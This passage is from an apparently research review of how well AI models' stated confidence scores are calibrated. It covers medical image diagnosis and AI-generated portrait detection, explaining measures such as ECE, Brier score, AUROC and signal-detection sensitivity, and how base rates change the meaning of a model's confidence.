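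Papers also differ in which bin they use for a score that falls on a boundary. The fact-checking paper counts a score of exactly 90 in the bin that ends at 90, together with any 85s. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) counts it in the bin that starts at 90, together with the 95s and 100s. If a model writes mostly multiples of five, this choice can move a large share of its answers into a different bin. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) avoids bins by using a smoothed version of ECE. When a model uses only a few different scores, researchers can also group the answers by exact score.

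Small samples push ECE upwards. If a perfectly calibrated model states 60% confidence on ten cases, each with a true 60% chance of being right, it will get exactly six right only about a quarter of the time. Any other result, higher or lower, counts as calibration error, and the average ECE is about 0.12. With 1,000 cases it would be about 0.01. Extra bins make the problem worse because each one holds fewer answers. Simulations in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) show that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) favours the name "estimated calibration error" as a reminder that the figure comes from a limited sample.

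Han and colleagues warn that their ECE figures may be unstable, because spreading 94 cases over ten bins leaves some bins nearly empty. GPT-5's ECE is 0.176 (95% confidence interval 0.096 to 0.278), and Gemini 3 Pro's is 0.208 (0.120 to 0.298). The intervals overlap too much for the study to establish which model is better calibrated.

ECE can also be low despite a rare but serious mistake. *Beyond ECE* (2026) proves that a set of N answers can include one wrong answer given with near-certainty and still have an ECE below 1/N, if the other answers are perfectly calibrated. For 1,000 X-rays, the ECE could be below 0.001 even if the wrong answer missed a tumour.

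Bunched scores affect discrimination as well as ECE. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of six models on guessing writers' ages from text, DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88.0 with a standard deviation of only 5.2. The paper concludes that the scores carried almost no information about individual answers. Missing scores can also create an artificial cluster. Dang and colleagues recorded a confidence of 50 whenever a model left out the number or didn't follow the format. If this happened more often on questions the model got right, the rule would lower its measured AUROC.

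### Several acceptable diagnoses and partial credit

All these measures treat an answer as either right or wrong. To score answers this way, Han and colleagues dropped the 236 of their 330 quiz cases that had no list of options. Their Brier score also uses only the confidence in the chosen option, so it ignores the model's confidence in the other four diagnoses.

For free-text diagnoses, measured calibration depends partly on how strictly the answers are marked. Suppose a model states 70% confidence in each of 100 diagnoses. It names the exact reference diagnosis in 50 cases, and in another 20 it names a condition that most doctors would also accept. A strict marker would find 50% accuracy and overconfidence of 20 points, while a lenient one would find 70% accuracy and perfect calibration. Because the same replies can produce either result, a study has to fix its marking rules before anyone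 looks at the confidence scores.

One possible compromise is partial credit, such as half a point for a plausible wrong diagnosis. Wang and colleagues show how to extend a proper scoring rule to outcomes between 0 and 1, though for a different purpose. If an answer earns credit t, its penalty is t times the penalty for a right answer plus (1 − t) times the penalty for a wrong one. For the Brier score, with stated confidence c, this gives t(1 − c)² + (1 − t)c², which is lowest on average when c equals the expected credit.

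But researchers usually prompt models for the probability of being right, not for expected credit. A model might judge that its diagnosis has a 40% chance of being exactly right and a 40% chance of being plausible but wrong, which earns half credit. Its expected credit is then 0.4 + 0.2 = 60%, so if it correctly reports 40%, it will look underconfident under partial credit unless the prompt explains the marking. AUROC requires two separate groups, so researchers must still decide whether to count half-credit answers as right or wrong.

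### How the mix of cases changes the result

A single calibration figure averages over easy and hard subjects. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 100 text questions from each of 20 medical specialties. Average ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance inflates all these figures somewhat, but the threefold difference suggests a hospital can't assume a model's overall ECE applies to every department.

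Calibration also depends on how common a condition is. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (2026) tests an older kind of AI system, which estimates the probability of disease from heart tracings, on patients from a new hospital database. The system ranked patients well for weak pumping of the heart, with a disease AUROC of 0.835, but it gave an average probability of 40% when only 16% of the patients had the condition. *Clinically credible MRI radiogenomics in adult-type diffuse gliomas* (2026), which is about predicting brain tumours' genetics from scans, describes the same pattern, in which a model can still rank new patients well even though its probabilities are no longer accurate.

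The heart study also shows how prevalence distorts Brier scores. The system scored 0.207 for thickened heart walls, which 22.4% of patients had, and a slightly better 0.191 for a leaking aortic valve, which 1.5% had. Always stating the disease's actual frequency would have scored about 0.174 and 0.015 respectively, so the system did a little worse than this baseline on the first condition and more than twelve times worse on the second. Researchers report this comparison as the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the system's Brier score to the baseline's, so a negative value means that the baseline did better.

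The AUROC of a language model's confidence can also change with the cases. Model B's AUROC of 0.92 comes entirely from the difference between the five wrists it marked 90 and the five it marked 60. If a hospital used the model only for difficult wrists like the second five, the model would mark every one 60 and be right once in five. Its AUROC would fall to 0.50, and its ECE would rise from 0.25 to 0.40.

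## Stated confidence on diagnoses from medical images

Studies of medical images have found two problems with models' confidence scores for their diagnoses, often in the same model. The scores can be too high overall, and they can be as high for wrong diagnoses as for right ones. Rescaling can correct only the first problem.

### Models from 2024

In 2025, Haupt and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on 2,298 wrist X-rays of 1,000 children. Nearly all the children had both a front and a side view. The models scored each image separately, and the researchers counted a child as having a fracture if a model answered "yes" for any of that child's images.

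| Model | Broken wrists found | Sound wrists recognised | Patients right | Mean confidence on right / wrong images | AUROC of signed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 14.4% | 49.9% | 56.1 / 65.4 | 0.493 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0% | 70.0% | 49.5% | 79.0 / 79.2 | 0.488 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.2% | 69.0% | 54.6% | 90.0 / 90.0 | 0.518 |

Half the children had a fracture, so guessing would get about 50% of them right. The models' accuracy was near chance, so their confidence scores had little accuracy to track. The last column uses the scores converted to a probability of fracture. A value of about 0.5 in that column means that an image of a broken wrist is no more likely to get a high score than an image of an unbroken one.

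Gemini's stated confidence was 90 for 99.4% of images and between 90 and 95 for the rest. If its accuracy on single images matched its accuracy on whole patients, these scores were about 35 points too high. Claude's median score was 95 for "no" answers and 90 for "yes" answers. Its mean was only 79, so some images must have received much lower scores, but it gave these low scores to right and wrong answers alike.

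GPT-4o seems to have been more confident when it was wrong, but probably only because it tended to give low numbers with "no" and high numbers with "yes". Since 56% of the 2,298 images showed no fracture, "no" would be right more often than "yes" even if the model were guessing, so more of the low numbers would go with correct answers.

The X-rays contained the information the models needed. Haupt and colleagues trained an older type of image classifier on X-rays of other children from the same hospital, and it got 82% of the test patients right, with probabilities that roughly matched the observed fracture rates. It caught 96% of displaced fractures, where the broken ends have moved apart, while Claude missed three quarters of them. The models' confidence scores were useless on wrists, but the study can't show whether a model that reads wrist X-rays well would give its mistakes lower scores.

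### Small open models and repeated questioning

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, tested four small open models on 1,179 questions with fixed answer options. The questions came from three collections for medical visual question answering (medical VQA), in which a model answers questions about medical images. When the researchers simply asked for a confidence score, all four models were badly calibrated, and their AUROC was close to 0.5. The researchers then tried a method they modelled on criminal interrogation:

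1. The model answers and states its confidence, after a warning that it will be punished for a wrong answer given with high confidence.
2. A second message challenges the answer, asks for a step-by-step explanation, or does both.
3. A separate text model, Llama 3 8B, reads the question, the answer, the first score and the model's defence, and writes a new score. It never sees the image.

| Model | ECE, plain request | ECE, after questioning | AUROC, plain request | AUROC, after questioning |
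|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 0.443 | 0.262 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Molmo | 0.277 | 0.198 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.256 | 0.145 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The method reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by about 40% on average, but AUROC stayed below 0.60. It mostly brought average confidence closer to accuracy, while the scores still barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

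Most of the reduction in ECE seems to have come from the text model. On one of the three collections, LLaVA-NeXT had an ECE of 0.352 with a plain request. Challenging its answers raised this to 0.411, but having the text model rescore them after the challenge lowered it to 0.192. In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Du and colleagues reported a test that kept the warning and the text model but dropped the second round of questions. LLaVA-Med's ECE was then 0.236, lower than with the full method, and its AUROC was 0.50. In the paper, they treat scores from this shortened version as unreliable, because the text model has no defence to read. But the result shows how far ECE can fall without any gain in telling right answers from wrong ones.

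Du and colleagues suggest that medical training may have damaged LLaVA-Med's calibration, because its ECE was much higher than that of the general-purpose Molmo. One reviewer objected that the paper did not report how often the models answered correctly. Without those figures, the difference could equally mean that LLaVA-Med was wrong more often at the same level of confidence.

Later comparisons don't settle whether medical training improves calibration. On brain scans, the medical model MedGemma-4B was about as badly calibrated as Gemma-3-4B, the general model it came from. *FOCUS* (2026), which tests models on eye images, reports the opposite of Du's result. In detecting diabetic eye disease, general multimodal models had an average ECE of 0.44, compared with 0.19 for medical ones. However, some of the confidence scores in *FOCUS* were not stated by the models.

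### Commercial models of 2025 and 2026

Later commercial models read some kinds of image well, and their confidence on those images can be fairly accurate. *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy* (2026) reports how well OpenAI's GPT-5 models judged whether images from inside the bladder showed a malignant or a benign finding. With the best of three prompts, GPT-5-Mini was right on 89.2% of images, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.053, and GPT-5 was right on 86.7%, with an ECE of 0.092. The newer GPT-5.2 was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.194 on the same prompt.

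In *Diagnostic Performance and Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Arun, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 257 bone X-rays from Radiopaedia, a public teaching site. Of these, 81 were normal and 176 showed one of seven kinds of tumour or similar lesion. The researchers uploaded them without any patient history to ChatGPT 5.3 and to the GPT-4.1 and Gemini versions of X-ray Interpreter, a public tool. The prompt asked whether the X-ray was normal, whether it suggested a tumour, and for the most likely diagnosis and the top three. It ended, "How confident are you in your primary diagnosis? (0–100%)".

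| Tool | Primary diagnosis right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 52.6% | 85.4% | +32.8 points |
| X-ray Interpreter, GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 91.1% | +54.9 points |
| X-ray Interpreter, Gemini | 56.1% | 88.6% | +32.5 points |

The least accurate tool was the most confident. The gaps are approximate, because weighting the paper's accuracy figures for the seven kinds of lesion by the number of images gives lower overall accuracies of 47%, 30% and 51%. The models may also have been trained on these public images, which would make the tools look more accurate than they would be on new patients.

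These scores were clearly too high, but the evidence that they didn't vary with accuracy is weaker. Arun and colleagues report that the GPT-4.1 tool was more confident in wrong answers than in right ones for two tumours, Ewing sarcoma and enchondroma. However, the tool didn't name any of the 29 Ewing sarcoma cases correctly, so there were no right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

All three tools were more confident when they reported no tumour. The GPT-4.1 version's mean confidence was 96% when it reported no tumour and 84% when it reported one. It never reported a tumour in a normal X-ray, but it missed 30% of tumours, so only about 60% of its "no tumour" answers on this set of images were right. A patient with a missed tumour would generally have received a more confident answer than a patient whose tumour the tool had found.

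*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 78 cases. For each case, a model saw photographs the patient had taken and gave up to three diagnoses, each with a confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 and had almost no relation to how difficult a case was (correlations of 0.05 to 0.18). At the highest confidence, the models agreed with the dermatologists only 47% to 67% of the time.

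Part of that shortfall reflects disagreement among the dermatologists. Dolphin and Knowles found that one dermatologist's first choice appeared on at least one of the other two's lists only 58% of the time. The 78 cases were also harder than average. A model as good as a dermatologist would look overconfident if it always gave a confidence of 5, even if some of its "wrong" diagnoses were correct.

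Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, was less confident than its accuracy justified. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues, 2026) tested it and Gemini Pro 3 between February and June 2026 on 200 cases of four blistering diseases that affect the mouth. Each case included a photograph, the patient's history and a description of the symptoms, and the models had to give the four diseases probabilities that added up to 100%. Biopsies and other laboratory tests had already established the correct diagnoses. Claude was right in 92.0% of cases but had an expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 0.251. Gemini was right in 86.0% and had an ECE of 0.083.

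Overconfidence alone can't explain Claude's ECE of 25 points. Claude was right 92% of the time, so it could be at most 8 points too confident on average, even if it always gave a confidence of 100%. If the ECE refers to the top diagnosis, at least 17 of the 25 points must therefore come from confidence scores that were too low. The written histories make this test easier than one with images alone, and the result may also depend on asking for four probabilities at once.

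### Scores that follow the answer

*ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a 2026 study, tested how well ChatGPT and Gemini detected heart attacks caused by a blocked artery from heart tracings. ChatGPT's mean confidence was 75.1% when it was right and 72.7% when it was wrong. Gemini's was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. Both differences were statistically significant, but a gap of one or two points is too small to help a doctor decide which tracing to check again.

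Gemini's confidence scores were also much too high. They stayed near 93%, and its Brier score was 0.400, which implies that it was right only about 55% of the time. Giving a confidence of 50% for every tracing would have produced a better Brier score of 0.25.

A model's confidence scores can also vary a good deal without separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models whether single brain MRI slices showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. They used 1,206 slices from 150 patients who had been treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 slices from 100 healthy volunteers. Two models, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, reason before answering.

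None of the eight models reached 70% balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of abnormal and normal slices identified correctly) on the patients' slices. Their stated confidence did not reflect this poor performance. MedGemma-4B's confidence averaged 95 even though it missed more than half of the abnormal slices, and the reasoning model Qwen3.6-27B's averaged 95 to 96.

Gemma-4-12B's scores depended almost entirely on which answer it gave:

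| Gemma-4-12B's answer | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Tumour" | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| "No tumour" | 90.5 | 90.5 |

Such scores can still correlate with being right. The covariance between the confidence c and the outcome y, which measures whether they rise and fall together, splits into two parts:

Cov(c, y) = q(1 − q) × (c₁ − c₀) × (a₁ − a₀) + W

q is the share of "tumour" answers. Mean confidence is c₁ for "tumour" answers and c₀ for "no tumour" answers, and a₁ and a₀ are the shares of those answers that are right. W is the part of the total that comes from differences in confidence between right and wrong answers of the same kind. For Gemma-4-12B, W is close to zero, so the sign of the total depends on whether the answer it gives more confidently is also right more often.

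For all eight models, the correlation between confidence and accuracy had opposite signs in glioma patients and healthy volunteers, though for some models it was close to zero in both groups. Gemma-4-12B was more confident when it answered "tumour" than when it answered "no tumour". On the glioma patients' slices, its "tumour" answers were right about 83% of the time and its "no tumour" answers about 44%, so higher confidence went with being right. On the healthy volunteers' slices, every "tumour" answer was wrong and every "no tumour" answer was right, so higher confidence went with being wrong (correlation −0.82).

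If Gemma-4-12B had stated a confidence of exactly 97 with every "tumour" and 90 with every "no tumour", its AUROC would have been about 0.71 on the patients' slices and 0 on the volunteers'. A researcher who tested only the patients' slices would conclude that the scores were moderately useful, although they added nothing to the answers. Before deciding that a model can recognise its own errors, researchers should compare its confidence in right and wrong answers that give the same finding. This check applies to GPT-4o's wrist scores and to the bone-tumour tools, where confidence also differed between the two possible findings.

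The brain scan results have two limitations. The correct labels came from experts' outlines on the scans, which included scarring and other effects of treatment, so a model could be marked wrong for missing something that a doctor would not call a tumour. Also, software had removed the skull from the patients' images but not from the volunteers'.

In an earlier audit of six of these models, *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026), the most accurate model was also the most confident when it was wrong. The questions covered the type and plane of the scan as well as tumours. Gemma-4-12B answered 67.0% of them correctly, and its mean confidence on wrong answers was 96.8. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 56.3% correctly and averaged 81.9 when wrong. Gemma-4-12B made fewer confident mistakes in total only because it made fewer mistakes.

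### Whether images make calibration worse

Calibration was much better on the written exam questions that Boie and colleagues gave to six commercial models. They first had each model explain and choose an answer. In a second message, they showed it the question and its answer and asked it to rate its certainty from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain").

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
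|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

These errors are far below the 0.26 to 0.44 that Du's small models had on medical images. But the difference doesn't show that the models are better at assessing their own answers on text. A model that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.05 on questions it gets right 90% of the time, and 0.45 on questions it gets right half the time. If images only make the questions harder, ECE will rise even though the model states the same confidence.

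Three of Boie's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, were also tested on the ultrasound quiz used by Han and colleagues. Claude and GPT-5 seem to have been less confident on the quiz than on the written exam questions, but the drop in confidence was smaller than the drop in accuracy. Claude's accuracy was 40 points lower and its ECE 28 points higher. GPT-5's accuracy was 24 points lower and its ECE 11 points higher. If nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, each model's average confidence was about 12 or 13 points lower on the quiz. This estimate is rough because the quiz differed from the exam questions in difficulty and in the prompt.

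An experiment using images of breast tissue is closer to a fair test because it changed what the models could see while keeping the cases the same. In March 2026, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, gave six commercial models 58 microscope images, 26 of them malignant. In a second condition, the models saw only a black-and-white mask marking where some of the cell nuclei were. Each model judged each case five times per condition and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.

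| What the models saw | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence when right minus when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 69.4% | 79.8 | +5.6 points |
| Mask only | 49.6% | 67.6 | −0.8 points |

When the models lost most of the image, their accuracy fell by 20 points and their confidence by 12, so the overconfidence gap grew from about 10 points to 18. Their confidence was still far too high for answers that were no better than guesses. With the mask alone, the scores were also flat.

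Even with the full image, the 5.6-point difference may overstate how well each model recognised its own errors, because it pools models with very different accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 99.3% of the time, while Grok 4.2 called nearly everything malignant and was right less than half the time. If the more accurate models also tended to state higher confidence, average confidence would be higher for right answers even if each model was equally confident when right and when wrong. The images have also been public since 2008, so a model may have seen some of them in training.

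Confidence scores can also be flat when models work only from text. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer patients' questions about written radiology reports and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Most ratings were 9 or 10, and their correlation with answer quality was at most 0.124. Grok rated all of its answers with clinically serious errors 8 or higher, GPT-4o mini 94% of its own, and Claude 62%. These models were right far more often than the models that read wrist images, so their high scores were closer to their accuracy, but the scores did little to identify the dangerous answers.

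Models from October 2026 are still less well calibrated on images than on text. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that return a probability for each answer option without writing any text. These probabilities are not stated confidence, but the study tested the same models on both text and images. Median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.05 to 0.07 on text and 0.11 to 0.17 on images. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions was overconfident on images, where only about 80% of its most confident answers were right.

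The probabilities still partly separated right from wrong answers about images. When Yang and colleagues kept only the more confident half of the answers, accuracy on images rose from 66–70% to 79–91%, depending on the model. Accuracy on text rose from 76–83% to 96–99%, so a confident answer about a text was much less likely to be wrong than one about an image.

These comparisons suggest that images raise calibration error mainly by making models less accurate, while their confidence falls by less than their accuracy does. GPT-5-Mini was both accurate and well calibrated on bladder images, which fits this explanation. Images may also weaken discrimination, but the text and image tasks in Yang's study asked different questions, which could account for the difference. A cleaner test would give a model the same cases once as images and once as a radiologist's written description of them.

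The encouraging results for the newest generative models are from text. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol, with a medium amount of reasoning, got 40 of 52 written questions right, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.872. All 23 answers to which it gave a probability of at least 0.90 were correct, but with so few answers, the true error rate at that level could be above 10%. None of the image studies described here measured a GPT-6 model's stated confidence.

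## Stated confidence on whether an image is real or AI-generated

Kim and colleagues measured stated confidence in two successive generations of models, using the same portraits and prompt. They tested 14 models on 22 and 23 June 2026 and five newer ones on 20 July. The best models in the first group matched adults in their twenties, while the best in the second beat them and gave much more accurate confidence scores. But most models still favoured one answer, "real" or "AI", which can make confidence scores badly wrong where fakes are rare.

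### The portrait test

The 198 test portraits were 66 real photographs and two AI-generated counterparts of each, one from ChatGPT-4o and one from Imagen 3. Each generator described the real photograph in words and then drew a new portrait from that description. Every request to the tested model also included four labelled examples, two real and two fake.

The human results come from a web experiment described in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026). Volunteers practised on four portraits with feedback, then judged 20 more from the same pool, half of them real. Kim and colleagues reanalysed the public data for 1,667 adults aged 20 to 69, who got 85.2% right on average. Accuracy fell from 88.5% for people in their twenties to 65.9% for people in their sixties.

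These volunteers rated their confidence only once, on a five-point scale, after the last portrait. More confident people tended to be more accurate (Spearman correlation 0.38), partly because older participants were less confident and less accurate. One rating per person can't show whether people were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, so this correlation can't be compared directly with the models' scores.

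### Confidence in June and July 2026

Eleven of the 14 June models were overconfident. Four of the five July models had a gap close to zero or below it. The table gives a selection, with mean confidence worked out from the other two columns:

| Model | Tested | Balanced accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.8% | 92.9 | +0.1 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | July | 88.6% | 82.9 | −5.7 points |
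| GPT-5.6 Terra | July | 87.1% | 82.0 | −5.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | June | 87.1% | 80.3 | −6.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June | 86.7% | 83.4 | −3.3 points |
| Kimi K3 | July | 80.9% | 80.1 | −0.8 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | June | 58.3% | 87.5 | +29 points |

Llama 4 Maverick was the least accurate of the 19 models, yet its stated confidence was higher than that of most others in the table. Its confidence exceeded its balanced accuracy by 29 points, and even that understates its overconfidence. Llama labelled almost every image real, which raised its balanced accuracy because real photographs count for half of that score but made up only a third of the 198 portraits. Its raw accuracy was only 45%, so its confidence was about 43 points too high. Switching from balanced to raw accuracy moves GPT-5.6 Sol's gap only from +0.1 to about +2 points.

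The July models were also better at giving lower confidence scores to wrong answers. In June, mean confidence on right answers ranged from 4.1 points below to 7.8 points above mean confidence on wrong answers, and for most models the two were within 2 points of each other. In July, mean confidence was higher on right answers by 8.5 points for Sol, 9.3 for Fable 5 and 12.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family as Sol.

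These differences are based on only 18 mistakes by Sol and 15 by Fable 5. They may also come partly from which answer the model gave, as with the brain-scan model that gave higher scores whenever it reported a tumour. Of Sol's 18 mistakes, 17 were fakes it had called real. If Sol simply gave scores about 15 points lower with every "REAL" than with every "AI", that would produce the whole 8.5-point difference without any ability to spot its own errors. That explanation is less likely for Fable 5. All its mistakes and most of its right answers were "AI", so its "AI" and "REAL" scores would have to differ by about 33 points to produce its difference. Kim and colleagues have released every answer with its score and outcome, so other researchers can check.

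Fable 5 and Sol also had the best Brier scores, 0.070 and 0.073. The best June score was 0.098, and Llama's was 0.437. Much of the improvement is due to higher accuracy. A model that was right as often as Fable 5 and stated a confidence of 92 every time would also have scored 0.070. Fable 5 gained by stating lower confidence on wrong answers, but lost as much by stating too little on right ones. Sol did somewhat better than the 0.083 it would have scored by stating the same confidence every time.

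The models' one-sentence reasons don't help a user decide which scores to believe. When a model mentioned overly smooth skin, its accuracy was 24 points above average on fakes and 78 points below average on real photographs. The phrase accompanied the answer "AI", whether or not that answer was right. Almost half the human participants said they had relied on feeling or intuition, but none of the models' 3,738 reasons mentioned guessing.

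### Answers that change with the examples

Kim and colleagues repeated the whole test five times, using different labelled examples each time. On average, the 19 models changed their answer at least once across the six runs on 25.7% of portraits. Fable 5 was the most stable, at 11.4%, while GPT-5.6 Terra changed its answer on 36.7%.

Some of this is random variation, since hosted models can give different replies to the same request even at temperature 0. Repeating an identical prompt changed 1.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, while using different examples changed 6.8%. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 9.1% and 11.4%, so most of its instability was not due to the examples.

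A calibration figure from a single run depends partly on chance. Sol's accuracy averaged 92.1% over the five extra runs but fell to 84.5% in one of them. If its mean confidence had stayed near 93% in that run, it would have been about 8 points overconfident instead of almost perfectly calibrated.

### Sensitivity and response bias

The July models' confidence was well calibrated in the usual sense, and the paper reports that confidence is improving. Its title nevertheless says that models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI portraits "but not their calibration". This criticism is based mainly on response bias, a tendency to give one answer regardless of the image.

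Signal detection theory separates response bias from the ability to tell real from fake. It assumes that every portrait gives the observer some amount of evidence that the image is AI-made. Fakes give more on average, but the two groups overlap. The observer answers "AI" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

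d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of fakes the observer calls AI. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of real photographs the observer calls AI. z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. c is negative when the observer leans towards answering "AI" and positive when the observer leans towards "real".

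Sol detected 115 of 132 fakes and raised one false alarm on 66 real photographs. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, Kim and colleagues add half a case to each count and one to each total. This gives Sol a hit rate of 86.8% and a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, with z values of 1.12 and −2.01. Its d′ is therefore 1.12 + 2.01 = 3.13, and its c is −½ × (1.12 − 2.01), or about +0.44.

| Model | Fakes caught | Real photographs called AI | d′ | c |
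|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% | 3.41 | −0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 3.13 | +0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 1.27 | −1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 1.11 | +1.45 |

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which applies these measures to models comparing photographs of animals, converts d′ into balanced accuracy. For an observer with no bias towards either answer, a d′ of 1 corresponds to 69%, a d′ of 2 to 84% and a d′ of 3 to 93%. By the same reasoning, Fable 5 could have reached about 96% instead of 88.6% if its cut-off had been at the midpoint. Sol's weaker bias lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point.

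Sensitivity (d′) averaged 2.33 for adults in their twenties, well below that of both July leaders, and fell to 0.87 for people in their sixties. Leaning (c) stayed close to zero at every age. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), training raised analysts' d′ by 0.36, and the small shift in c towards "AI" was not statistically significant.

These values of c don't establish that individual people are more balanced than models, because each human value is an average over an age group, whereas each model counts as one observer. A group of suspicious and trusting people would also average near zero. To show that individual people are more balanced, a study would have to compare how widely c varies among people and among models.

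A model can be well calibrated and still lean towards calling images AI-generated. For example, a model might judge 100 fakes and 100 real photographs, catch every fake and wrongly call 23 of the photographs AI. Of its 123 "AI" answers, 100 are right, or 81%, and all 77 of its "REAL" answers are right. If it states 81% confidence with every "AI" and 100% with every "REAL", it is perfectly calibrated. Yet all 23 errors are on real photographs, and the accurate confidence score doesn't help a person whose genuine portrait is called AI.

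A confidence score can at least let the user move the cut-off, for example by acting only on "AI" answers with scores above 90. Pirogov (2025), in *Visual Language Models as Zero-Shot Deepfake Detectors*, points out that companies that verify identities can't balance missed fakes against wrongly rejected customers if a model answers only yes or no. But moving the cut-off helps only if false alarms tend to get lower scores than correct detections.

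### When fakes are rare

Half the portraits in a session with human participants were fake, as were two thirds of the portraits the models judged. Fakes make up a far smaller share of images in most places where someone might use a detector. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of specialised detectors, gives 1% as a plausible share for a general stream of online images.

If Fable 5 checked 10,000 images, 100 of them AI-generated, and performed as it did on the portraits, it would correctly flag all 100. It would also flag 22.7% of the 9,900 real images, or about 2,250. Only about 4% of the roughly 2,350 flagged images would be AI-generated.

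| Share of images that are fake | Fable 5's "AI" answers that are right | Sol's "AI" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 67% (the 198 portraits) | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 81% | 98% |
| 10% | 33% | 86% |
| 1% | 4% | 37% |

The figures in both columns are rough. Fable 5 did worst in the run with the original examples, and averaged 91.9% balanced accuracy over the other five. If it still caught every fake in those five runs, its false-alarm rate was about 16%. At that rate, if 1% of images were fake, about 6% of the images it flagged would be fake. Sol's false-alarm rate is based on one false alarm in 66 photographs, so the true rate could be several times higher. In a small extra test with maximum reasoning effort, Sol raised no false alarms, but 66 photographs are too few to rule out a rate of 4%.

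Even a very good detector has this problem. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) considers a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real images. When 1% of images are fake, about 48% of its flags are correct. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, about nine in ten alerts from a combination of detectors would be false at the same share of fakes.

The same error affects stated confidence. Fable 5's wrong answers were all real photographs that it called AI-generated, and its mean confidence and the 9.3-point difference imply that its confidence in those answers averaged about 74. If its scores stayed the same in the stream of 10,000, its average confidence in the images it flagged would be roughly 74, but only 4% of them would be fake. Fable 5 was 5.7 points underconfident on the test set, but it would be about 70 points overconfident on the answers that lead to an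 accusation.

The average over all answers can hide this. Sol would be right about 98% of the time in the same stream, because nearly all the images are real photographs and it recognises those well. Its mean confidence would still be near 93, so it would look slightly underconfident overall, even though almost two thirds of its "AI" answers would be wrong.

A user who knows the share of fakes can correct a score for it. On a test set that is half fake, a well-calibrated "AI, 90" means nine fakes for every real photograph, or odds of 9 to 1. If the share of fakes elsewhere is π, the odds become:

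new odds = test odds × π / (1 − π)

With π at 1%, the new odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, so the image has an 8% chance of being fake. For a perfectly calibrated answer of "AI, 99", the chance is 50%. To be 90% sure that an image in this stream is fake, the user would need a test-set confidence of about 99.9%, which a scale of whole numbers can't express. The correction also assumes that the fakes and the real images resemble those in the test, apart from their proportions.

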